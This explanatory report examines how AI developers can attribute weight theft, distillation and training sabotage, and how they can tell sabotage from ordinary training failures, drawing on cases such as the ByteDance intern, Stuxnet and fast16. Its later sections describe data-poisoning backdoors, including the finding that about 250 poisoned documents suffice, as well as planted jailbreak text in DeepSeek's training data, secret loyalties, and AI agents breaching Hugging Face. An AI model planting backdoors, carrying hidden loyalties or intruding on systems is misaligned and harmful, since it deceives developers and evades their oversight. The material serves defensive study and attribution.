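# Attributing sabotage and theft among rival AI developers

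## What attribution is and what AI developers have suffered so far

Attribution means finding out who is responsible for an intrusion, theft or act of sabotage, and judging how confident to be in the answer. It can be harder than solving a burglary because someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief also often works from another country through other people's computers, and may have an employer who will deny involvement.

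AI developers, the companies that train large models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, now hold assets that competitors and governments want. Their options after a break-in depend on identifying who did it. A lawsuit needs a defendant, and a government cannot impose sanctions without a target. Pacts between rival developers have the same problem. If one side's training run collapses and nobody can tell whether the other side caused it, the pact is at risk whether or not the other side was responsible.

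### What a rival could want

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND, the US research organisation, says they encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, attributes the weights' value to the computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. A thief could in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars, and counts everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states among the possible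 thieves.

Motive narrows this wide field of suspects only a little. Banerjee, whose forum post carries the caveat that it was hastily written, doubts that a thief would make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI on price. The exception would be an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on the market. If Banerjee is right, the people most likely to steal weights are those who want to use the model themselves, though a thief could also profit through extortion without running the model.

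Rivals may want more than a model's weights. A rival with its own chips and engineers might prefer the training methods, such as which data mixtures worked, which designs failed, and how the developer rescued a failing run. Rivals may also want a model's outputs, because a weaker model can learn from a stronger one's answers. A rival that can't steal anything may still gain from sabotage that delays a competitor by, say, three months.

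Four harms correspond to these motives. One is weight theft, the copying of a model's weights without permission. Another is training sabotage, which is deliberate damage to a model's training, either by spoiling the run or by planting hidden behaviour that appears only later.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, is harder to classify because it is often innocent, and the harm lies in doing it without permission. Lawfare describes distillation attacks as a cheap way to improve less capable models, but developers also distil with permission. Even the US agencies that accuse Chinese companies of abusing the method accept it as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

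An employee with legitimate access can steal trade secrets without a break-in by taking code or design documents to a competitor. US prosecutors alleged that a former Google engineer did this and indicted the engineer in 2024. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the case.

An investigator starts with different information after each kind of harm. After an insider theft, the list of suspects is fairly short and their real names are known. Distillation leaves customer accounts, though the names on them may be false. Sabotage may leave no evidence except a model that performs worse than expected.

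In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what AI security most needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance. The ranking measures expert worry, not the number of attacks. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services.

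### Four questions

Investigators first have to establish whether there was an attack at all. Training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, and a strange login may be an engineer on holiday. If there was an attack, they identify which machines and accounts were involved, and the victim's own logs often contain much of the evidence. They then try to identify the operator, meaning the person, team or automated system that carried out the attack. Finally, they try to determine whether the operator had a sponsor, meaning a company or state that backed the operator or on whose behalf it acted.

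Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Intruders breached Mercor, an AI recruitment company that also handles data from model developers, through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a group called TeamPCP had compromised. But Tom's Hardware reported that another group, Lapsus$, used the opening against Mercor and had chosen the company deliberately. An investigator who traced the compromised software to TeamPCP and stopped there would have blamed the wrong group for the breach. Identifying Lapsus$ also does not establish whether anyone paid for the attack, which would be worth knowing because the intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data from a company whose clients include several AI developers.

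Doubt also accumulates from one answer to the next. Suppose an investigator is 90 per cent sure of each answer, given that the earlier ones are right. The chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. This figure can be too low, because investigators sometimes learn a later answer first. An intercepted message or a defector from the sponsor's offices may establish who ordered an operation before anyone has worked out which servers it used. Governments occasionally have such evidence, but developers mostly do not because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence.

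### What "high confidence" means

People who attribute attacks rarely state their confidence as a percentage. US intelligence agencies grade theirs as low, moderate or high, and their declassified January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election explains the grades. High confidence generally rests on high-quality information from multiple sources. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher grade. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or the sources are of doubtful reliability. Even a high-confidence judgement might be wrong, according to the assessment.

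The confidence grade therefore describes the evidence behind a judgement. The agencies use separate terms for how probable they think an event is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards of analysis, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. To avoid confusing readers, it bars analysts from putting a confidence grade and a probability term in the same sentence. Readers could easily take "high confidence" to mean a probability close to 100 per cent.

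The grades depend heavily on judgement. In the 2017 assessment the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that the Russian government wanted to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only moderate confidence. At least one high-confidence judgement has also been badly wrong. In October 2002 the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but the survey group that searched the country after the invasion found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions.

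One famous failure does not give an error rate either. Measuring that rate would require a long series of attributions, each with its stated grade, and the true culprit in every case. An agency that is wrong one time in twenty still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 59 independent cases right in a row (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). An outsider would therefore need to see about sixty straight successes to say with 95 per cent confidence that the agency errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten straight successes would rule out only error rates above about 26 per cent. There are nowhere near sixty public cases of attacks on AI developers in which the culprit is known.

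Companies have borrowed the intelligence agencies' terms without a common rule for using them, and often choose vaguer ones. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a "suspected China-based group", had emailed malware to OpenAI staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's security controls stopped the emails. "Suspected" has no fixed place on the agencies' scale, and "China-based" describes the group's location without identifying a sponsor.

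Official statements can also be firmer about one question than another. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies outright as distillers of American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). But they said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying it sponsored it. If the advisory follows the directive's scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent.

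### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts could still have occurred, because a developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and not disclose it. Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers.

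Since then, no confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models, has become public. Several incidents in 2026 were similar enough that they need to be distinguished from weight theft. In April, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too sensitive for public release (Davies, 2026, *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*). The report concerned use of the model, not possession of its weights.

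In May, days after an attack contaminated some of the software packages that the French developer Mistral AI distributes, a forum account under the TeamPCP name offered to sell about 5 gigabytes of what it described as Mistral's internal repositories and source code. The asking price was no more than $25,000, which is very little if the data was a leading developer's training code. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the criminals had compromised a codebase management system, but said that the data was outside its core repositories and that its research environments were untouched.

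Mistral AI's own advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages*, describes an even smaller incident, with one affected developer device and no impact on the company's infrastructure. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that no public evidence showed the files were genuine at the time of the offer. Outsiders have to rely on accounts from a seller with good reason to exaggerate the breach and a victim with good reason to play it down.

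The nearest thing to a theft of model weights happened outside the AI industry. In June, the extortion group FulcrumSec began publishing files from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk after the company refused to pay a $25 million ransom (Paganini, 2026, *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*). AI assets made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes the group said it had taken. According to Information Age, the group released three models as samples, including one built for Novo Nordisk's internal data, and admitted that nearly all of what the models could do was "over our heads". Paubox reported that a second release contained 30 models and 70 datasets by the group's count.

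Novo Nordisk (2026) acknowledged unauthorised access to a limited number of internal systems and confirmed that pseudonymised clinical-trial data had been exposed. Paganini noted that by mid-June the company had not validated the full scope of FulcrumSec's claims. If the files are what FulcrumSec says they are, the group stole model weights, though from specialised research models and not a frontier system. Unlike in the usual case, the thieves announced themselves and it is unclear what they stole. However, the name they gave is a pseudonym and does not identify any person.

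An older case at OpenAI is more informative about attribution. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. An outsider had stolen the kind of trade secrets that a disloyal insider might take.

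The public learned of the OpenAI hack in July 2024 from the New York Times, which relied on two anonymous sources. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the story, reports that OpenAI's executives informed the board and told employees at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They told nobody outside the company, reasoning that the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private person who had "no known ties" to any foreign state and posed no threat to national security, so they did not report the breach to the FBI or other law enforcement.

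That belief is a weak answer to the question about a sponsor. An investigator finds "no known ties" both when there are none and when they are well hidden. The Times report gives no evidence for the belief. The decision based on it also ruled out one good way to test it, since the FBI could have checked the traces against cases and intelligence that OpenAI had never seen. OpenAI may well have been right, but nobody outside the company can tell.

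Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, who called the dismissal politically motivated. The company denied that the security concerns had led to the dismissal. It also disputed Aschenbrenner's account of its security, including of this breach, which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before Aschenbrenner joined. The memo is evidence that people inside OpenAI were worried, but it doesn't help identify the hacker.

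As a result, few cases are known, and the culprit has been identified in far fewer. Even when the culprit is identified, forensic work may have contributed little. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, the victim could not tell whose model had powered them until OpenAI said that it was its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted channels for sharing information about incidents second in importance, just behind the deterrence strategy. Such channels would make more cases known, at least to those with access, but would not by themselves identify the culprits. For now, evidence on how often attribution succeeds comes mostly from intrusions into other kinds of organisation, where a court, a spy or the culprit has eventually revealed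 who was responsible.

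## Telling sabotage from accident in a training run

An investigator must first establish whether there was an attack at all. This is especially hard when a training run fails, because runs routinely break down by accident. A developer that misjudges the cause may accuse an innocent rival, or may replace a few parts and leave a saboteur in place.

### How runs fail on their own

Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. The chips have to work in sync, so a fault in one can stop the whole job. The best-known public figures come from Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. GPU failures accounted for 30.1 per cent of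 the total and faults in GPU memory for another 17.2 per cent.

Those figures date from 2024. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports newer ones from a run on about 32,000 GPUs, which averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day in total with the usual eight GPUs per server. The Llama 3 run works out at 3.8 per 1,000 servers, so servers seem to have become more dependable, but developers also use many more of them. At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day.

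*MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between GPUs, cites an even more pessimistic estimate. If each link between a server's network card and its switch lasts five years on average (about 43,800 hours), the first failure among 100,000 links should come after roughly 26 minutes.

Silent data corruption is harder to notice than a crash, because a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was training. In the run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, around 5 per cent of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but finding a root cause took from several hours to several days.

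Engineers also watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error that should fall during training. A sudden jump in the loss looks much the same whether the cause is a bad batch of data, an unstable setting, a corrupted calculation or a bug. Over three months, ByteDance's monitoring detected 38,236 failures that came with an explicit error and 5,948 that did not, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. It caught the failures without an explicit error by looking for signs such as a fivefold spike in the loss, by which time the fault was already affecting training. Software can also fail. The engineers on the 32,000-GPU run encountered a fatal bug in the firmware of their storage drives and occasional lockups in the operating system.

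Many failures are never explained because restarting the run fixes them. *Leto* (2026), which describes a crash-recovery system, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs. A smaller study, on 256 GPUs, put the share that a restart can fix at 73 per cent. A team under deadline that gets its run back in ten minutes has little reason to investigate. Repair logs don't reliably show the cause either. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that a machine's removal doesn't prove a hardware defect, because operators also remove machines that are merely slow or that they distrust.

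### What the base rate does to suspicion

Suppose that someone sabotaged a run like Llama 3's once, so that the engineers face 420 interruptions, 419 of them accidents. The chance that any one of them is the sabotage is 1 in 420, or about 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that a suspicious sign, such as an unexplained login shortly before the crash, accompanies 90 per cent of sabotage and 5 per cent of accidents. About 21 accidents will show the sign too, so the chance that an interruption with the sign is sabotage is 0.9 / (0.9 + 20.95), or about 4 per cent. For even odds, the sign would have to appear in no more than about one accident in 466.

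Counting failures does not help much in telling sabotage from accident. If failures were independent and a run was expected to have 419 interruptions, the count would typically vary by about 20 (the square root of 419) by chance, so 440 would not be unusual. Real failures also cluster, as the seven bad machines show, which makes the normal variation larger.

The calculation doesn't show that sabotage is rare, because it concerns a single failure and assumes one attack in the run. A developer that has been warned by an intelligence agency should start from a higher figure. The calculation does show that it is worth looking for traces that accidents almost never leave. For example, a worn-out memory chip can crash a job, but it can't write a program and save it in somebody's folder.

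### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found traces like that in 2024. Its case is the clearest public example of someone interfering with an AI company's training runs, and the person responsible has admitted part of it.

In a November 2024 notice to staff, ByteDance said that a former intern surnamed Tian, unhappy with how the team shared out resources, had written and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs that June and July. ByteDance had ended the internship in August. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), quotes the notice and identifies the intern as Tian Keyu.

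By then, posts on Chinese social media were alleging damage of up to $10 million and describing an intern who attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless" (Fortune, 2024). In some versions of the story, more than 8,000 GPUs were affected. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated. It said the interference had affected a research project in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company had an interest in a low figure, but also some reason to prefer a high one, because it was about to sue for damages.

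The most detailed account of how the team identified the intern comes from former colleagues. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) summarises a document they circulated in October 2026. The team had investigated intermittent faults for months. The faults affected only a few machines at a time, so the engineers could not tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code was to blame. They reread logs and reran jobs on other machines. When a run recovered after a change, they still did not know whether the change had fixed it.

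On 30 July 2024, a team member looking into another fault happened to find that someone had altered the code that feeds data into training on one machine. The change did not look like normal development work. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had ever logged in. The next day, the document says, the team found a large amount of code in Tian's personal directory that appeared to be meant to damage training runs.

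This evidence is good because each piece supports the others. Altered code shows that a person was involved, the login record narrows the suspects to two, and the directory points to one of them. But the evidence is also one-sided, because the people whose work suffered wrote the document, and three of them signed it. Phoenix found public traces consistent with the witnesses' accounts of their careers, but this does not test their claims about the code.

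Tian's admission mostly settles who was responsible, but it came late. ByteDance insiders told Phoenix that Tian at first repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted to about five manual interventions over some ten days, using a program written with GPT's help that made another intern's jobs stop or hang. Tian said that intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs while managers did nothing. The former colleagues describe much more interference, with four months of disruption to two projects, including a video model that ByteDance considered strategically important.

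ByteDance sued in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The trial court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also had to forfeit all wages from the internship. Tian has called the award fair. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

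The operator is known, there is no sign of a sponsor, and two years later the two sides still dispute how much damage was done. The failure rates above suggest why. A video model training on a large cluster in mid-2024 would have had plenty of ordinary faults. Once the team knew about a saboteur, it could easily have blamed sabotage for all of them, while Tian has every reason to put nearly all of them down to chance. Neither side can prove its estimate of the damage unless someone kept the altered files and matched them to particular failures.

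### Stuxnet and fast16

The search was short because the intern was an insider and few people had logins. Two older pieces of malware, which attacked physics and engineering work rather than AI, show that sabotage can pass for malfunction for a long time when outsiders design it to.

Stuxnet targeted the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It made them spin at damaging speeds while feeding the operators false readings, and its makers wanted gradual losses that the engineers could not trace to a single cause. Iran's centrifuges were already fragile. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). With at most 8,692 installed, that means up to about 870 broken centrifuges a year.

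In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant within a few months. This was above the normal rate, but not by enough to rule out bad parts. Even after Stuxnet had become public and its code had been partly deciphered, Albright and colleagues called it only a "reasonable explanation" for the damage. They also considered poor manufacturing, but noted that it did not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, which further hid the effect.

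Symantec, which did much of the analysis of Stuxnet, found evidence that the malware was in development by 2005 and deployed in 2007, according to Datamation's *Stuxnet Malware Older Than Most Believed*. It went unrecognised for about three years, until 2010, when it was discovered because it had accidentally spread beyond Natanz and crashed other people's computers. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* states without qualification that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet and that a Dutch mole installed it. That account is widely accepted, but it rests on journalists' sources, and neither government has formally acknowledged the operation.

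The other program, fast16, stayed hidden much longer. Its main components carry build dates from the summer of 2005. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools, including a list of instructions for operators who found someone else's malware on a target computer. The instruction for fast16 was, in effect, to ignore it. That October, someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne noticed it in 2019 but took years to work out its purpose, eventually succeeding with the help of AI. SentinelOne published *fast16* (2026) in April 2026, nearly 21 years after the build dates. Even then, only one of VirusTotal's scanning engines flagged the file, and with limited confidence.

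Fast16's behavior resembles deliberate silent data corruption. SentinelOne found that it introduced small, systematic errors into high-precision calculations. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated the calculation on one of them would get the same wrong answer. Symantec's *Fast16* narrowed the target to simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, in two commercial engineering programs.

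Symantec also found a hint of how the victims reacted. The attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after supporting a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had noticed that something was wrong, blamed a bug in the newer version, and gone back to the old one. Symantec's researchers treat this as anecdotal evidence, and nobody outside knows whether the victims ever found the malware.

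No one has proved which organisation made fast16. Its entry in the NSA's list suggests that the agency regarded it as friendly, and Zero Day concludes that the United States, Israel or another ally probably made it. SentinelOne noted that the code contains old-fashioned version markers, typical of engineers from older Unix environments that are often associated with government work. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran, although David Albright, the physicist it quotes, says that other countries such as North Korea can't be excluded.

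A developer whose training run is producing bad numbers can check whether the errors stay with particular machines or appear wherever the same software runs, which is useful but not conclusive. A faulty chip affects the machine it sits in, but the ByteDance faults also appeared on only a few machines, because someone had altered only those. And fast16 defeated the obvious test of using a different computer. The developer therefore has to compare the software installed on each machine with a copy known to be clean, and repeat part of the calculation on equipment outside the suspect network.

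Zero Day notes that after Stuxnet, Iranian engineers had reason to suspect an attack whenever equipment glitched. One proven case of sabotage could give rival AI developers the same reason for suspicion, and they would have several glitches a day.

### Degrading a model and subverting it

Everything so far concerns runs that stop or go visibly wrong. An attacker can also let the run finish and change what the model learns. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide such attacks by their purpose. Model sabotage makes the model worse, for example less intelligent or less efficient. Model subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker, and may leave the model otherwise as good as before. (Banerjee and Aarne leave bugs in the training infrastructure, which is roughly what the ByteDance intern caused, outside their study but consider them plausible.)

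Performance tests make a degraded model fairly easy to detect, but they don't reveal the cause. Poor data or a failed design can lower scores just as sabotage can. Direct tampering with the weights leaves clearer evidence. Developers regularly save copies of the model and record its loss, so a sudden deterioration between two copies stands out. A cryptographic checksum reveals when someone has swapped a finished model for another, but it is less useful during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step.

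Subversion ranges from the obvious to the speculative. A model with a general political slant will show it to anyone who asks enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger, which testers are unlikely to type by chance. Banerjee and Aarne treat secret loyalties, where a model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger, as the most speculative form. They judged that current models could not yet scheme in this way but might soon be able to.

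A small amount of data can plant a backdoor in a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this with poisoned documents, written to teach a model a hidden response. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 of these documents were enough for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only one or two words in every million.

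The experiment planted a harmless behaviour, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. It does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more complicated behaviour, or to affect today's much larger models. Banerjee and Aarne think the number may hold for models of any size, but the experiment did not test that. Even if a frontier model required ten times as many documents, inspectors would be unlikely to find them by browsing. If a collection of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones and inspectors read 100,000 at random, they have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing even one.

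### Tracing poisoned data to its source

Investigators do better when they already have an example of the bad behaviour and work backwards. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that starts from a known wrong answer given by the model. The tool groups the training examples by their effect on the model, then discards each group that the wrong answer doesn't depend on. After repeated rounds, mostly poisoned examples are left. In the paper's tests, more than 98 per cent of the examples the tool finally identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96 per cent of all the poisoned examples.

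Those tests used image classifiers and malware detectors, which are far smaller than frontier language models. Later researchers have tried to link a language model's behaviour to particular training examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite one such method, by Berdoz and colleagues, but still list as an open problem whether a developer that knows what the backdoor does can reliably find the data responsible. In some published attacks, the model infers the harmful behaviour from innocent-looking training examples that never show it, so searching the data for that behaviour would find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting this kind of poison.

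Tracing also depends on records that the developer has to keep before it suspects anything. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of web material, and which model wrote any model-generated text. The developer should log every filter and alteration applied to the data. It also needs to record which batch of data was used at each step, along with the random seeds and settings, so that it can replay a suspicious stretch of training. Without a replay, auditors may struggle to rule out sabotage. The developer has to store all these records where an insider cannot edit them unnoticed.

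A complete record of a training run would take up a huge amount of storage. A model with a trillion parameters occupies about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it at each of 100,000 training steps would fill 200 petabytes, not counting anything else an auditor might want. Banerjee and Aarne concede that storage would be a major bottleneck and that nobody has a scalable solution yet. Most developers will have to rely on occasional copies, which may show roughly when a behaviour appeared but not which documents caused it.

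If the tracing works, how much investigators learn about the culprit depends on where the poison entered. The data for the later stages of training is mostly private, and tampering with it generally takes inside access. The developer can then check its own logs, as the ByteDance team did, and may end up with a short list of names. The early stages use text from the public internet, which an attacker can poison without access to the developer's systems. Investigators can then trace the poison to a web page or code repository, and from there to the account that posted it. Even the intended victim may be unclear, because several developers collect the same pages and the attacker can't control whose filters let them through.

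Banerjee and Aarne describe one case of this kind outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. The public knows who did it because Pliny co-wrote an account of it. If Pliny had kept quiet, the best data tracing available could have led DeepSeek to the repositories and an account name. Identifying the person behind the account would have required evidence from outside the model, such as the hosting company's login records.

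## Tracing an intrusion to its operators

Investigators can trace a server or an account to the people who used it through several kinds of evidence, such as a hosting company's login records. Intruders sometimes plant such evidence so that someone else gets the blame, a trick known as a false flag. Evidence that is hard to fake is therefore more reliable. Attribution also depends on who is investigating, because a developer examining its own servers sees much less than a security company with hundreds of clients, which in turn sees less than an intelligence agency.

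### The kinds of evidence

Intruders usually connect to a victim through hijacked computers and rented servers, and they register internet domains to control their malware. Setting this up takes time and money, so groups tend to reuse it. An address that turns up in two break-ins suggests the same people carried out both. Investigators call such a trace an indicator of compromise.

The victim usually sees only the last computer in the chain. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that a rented server can reveal more, because the rental company may have registration details and logs. Intruders can easily hide their own addresses, but making an attack come from a particular rival's servers is harder because they must first get control of those servers.

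Investigators can trace malware through code it shares with earlier programs, because programmers reuse code that works. Anyone with samples of both programs can look for matches, but how much a match proves depends on who could have had the code. Symantec concluded that the makers of Duqu, a spying program, had Stuxnet's source code and not just the finished program, which any victim could have copied. This suggested that Duqu came from Stuxnet's authors or people close to them.

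Most code matches are weaker evidence. Some modules are too common to help identify anyone, and the security company FireEye has described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same tools to several groups. Cisco Talos, a security research team, warns that a group may also copy features of another group's malware to mislead analysts. This is easy to do because samples of well-known malware circulate widely.

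An intruder's habits, or tradecraft, such as the style of its deceptive emails and the order in which it uses its tools, take more effort to copy. An impostor would have to know them in detail and keep them up throughout the operation. Copying them is easier once security companies have published them, and AI agents may make it easier still. A company that investigates many break-ins can recognise a habit, but a victim of only one can't tell a habit from a one-off choice. Analysts also disagree about where one group ends and another begins, so different companies may attribute the same incident to different groups.

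Investigators often use working hours and language as clues. In a case against five Chinese army officers, US prosecutors noted that the intruders' malware checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in malware called Careto that it thought few non-native speakers would use. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue fairly easy to fake. Even genuine working hours give only a rough location, because Shanghai shares its time zone with the rest of China and with Singapore, Manila and Perth. Faking a schedule does become harder over time, since somebody has to work those hours for years.

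Much of the most convincing published evidence comes from operators' mistakes. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on an anonymising service before joining a chat that the FBI was watching, revealing his real internet address. The security company CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy" to a real name and then to an online photo album, whose pictures led to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. An intruder can fake a mistake, but it is much harder to fake years of ordinary online activity that began before the attack. Some of these traces are public, while others are in the records of email and chat providers. Rid and Buchanan found FireEye and Kaspersky more sceptical of this method than some of their competitors.

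An intruder's choice of victims can also narrow the list of suspects. Theft of card numbers suggests criminals, while theft of product designs suggests a competitor in a country that practises economic espionage. In one espionage campaign, the malware searched infected computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", and few thieves could sell what such searches would find. Faking such a pattern takes effort, because the intruder has to go after targets it doesn't want. But the pattern only appears across many victims, and it helps little when many suspects want the same thing, such as a frontier model's weights.

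The best evidence comes from inside the attacker's own network. Schneier, in *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense*, quotes Buchanan's account of files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The NSA had penetrated the networks of a Chinese group it called BYZANTINE CANDOR and obtained the group's new tools, their source code and information about its future targets. An internal NSA newsletter article (2011) describes "fourth party collection", in which the agency used Chinese intruders' operations to see what they had taken from others, including the United Nations.

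To fake evidence gathered from inside its own network, a group would have to know that someone was watching and deceive the watcher there. In practice only states can collect this evidence, because a company that broke into an attacker's computers would usually be committing a crime. States seldom publish it, because the attacker would then learn where it is being watched.

### Attribution as a process of judgement

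Identifying an intruder from these traces takes judgment as well as technical analysis. Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a process with three layers, each with its own questions and specialists, and argue against treating it as a technical puzzle that is either solved or unsolved. On the technical layer, investigators work out how the intruder got in and what they did. On the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with other information, such as the political situation, to develop competing explanations of what kind of attack it was and what kind of attacker could have carried it out. On the strategic layer, leaders and senior analysts judge who was responsible and why.

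Attribution can start on any layer, and a newly found file may overturn the leading explanation. Uncertainty tends to grow towards the strategic layer, because analysts can rarely tell from the code used in an intrusion why someone wanted access. For that reason, Rid and Buchanan want senior people to challenge the analysts' conclusions and, in serious cases, to have a separate team re-examine the evidence. They also consider publication part of the process, because outsiders who can inspect the evidence may find errors or add to it.

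Intelligence officers call the range of sources an investigation can draw on its "aperture". Moonlight Maze was a series of break-ins at US government agencies, military contractors and universities that came to light in 1998. Military investigators began with the FBI's forensic data, then widened the aperture to include intercepted communications and human sources. They also looked through old aerial photographs of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Sources beyond the forensic data eventually allowed them to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

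Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. The quality of an attribution also depends on the time available and the intruder's skill, although they expect even skilled intruders to make mistakes. They write that attribution "is what states make of it", meaning that governments decide how much to spend on an answer and when it is good enough to act on. Their account draws mostly on companies' published reports, along with interviews, and describes how to do attribution well but doesn't measure how often the answers are right.

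### A worked example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why it matters so much how hard traces are to fake. Suppose an AI developer has suffered a break-in and investigators have three suspects, A, B and C. Before looking at the traces, they put the probability that each is responsible at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes estimating such starting figures for states that might hire hackers by asking which of them have the capacity and the incentive to do so, before considering any features of the attack.

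The investigators then find a piece of malware that resembles A's earlier work. They would expect to find it with probability 0.6 if A did it, and with probability 0.1 if B or C did. Bayes' rule multiplies each suspect's starting probability by the probability of the trace, then divides by the total:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

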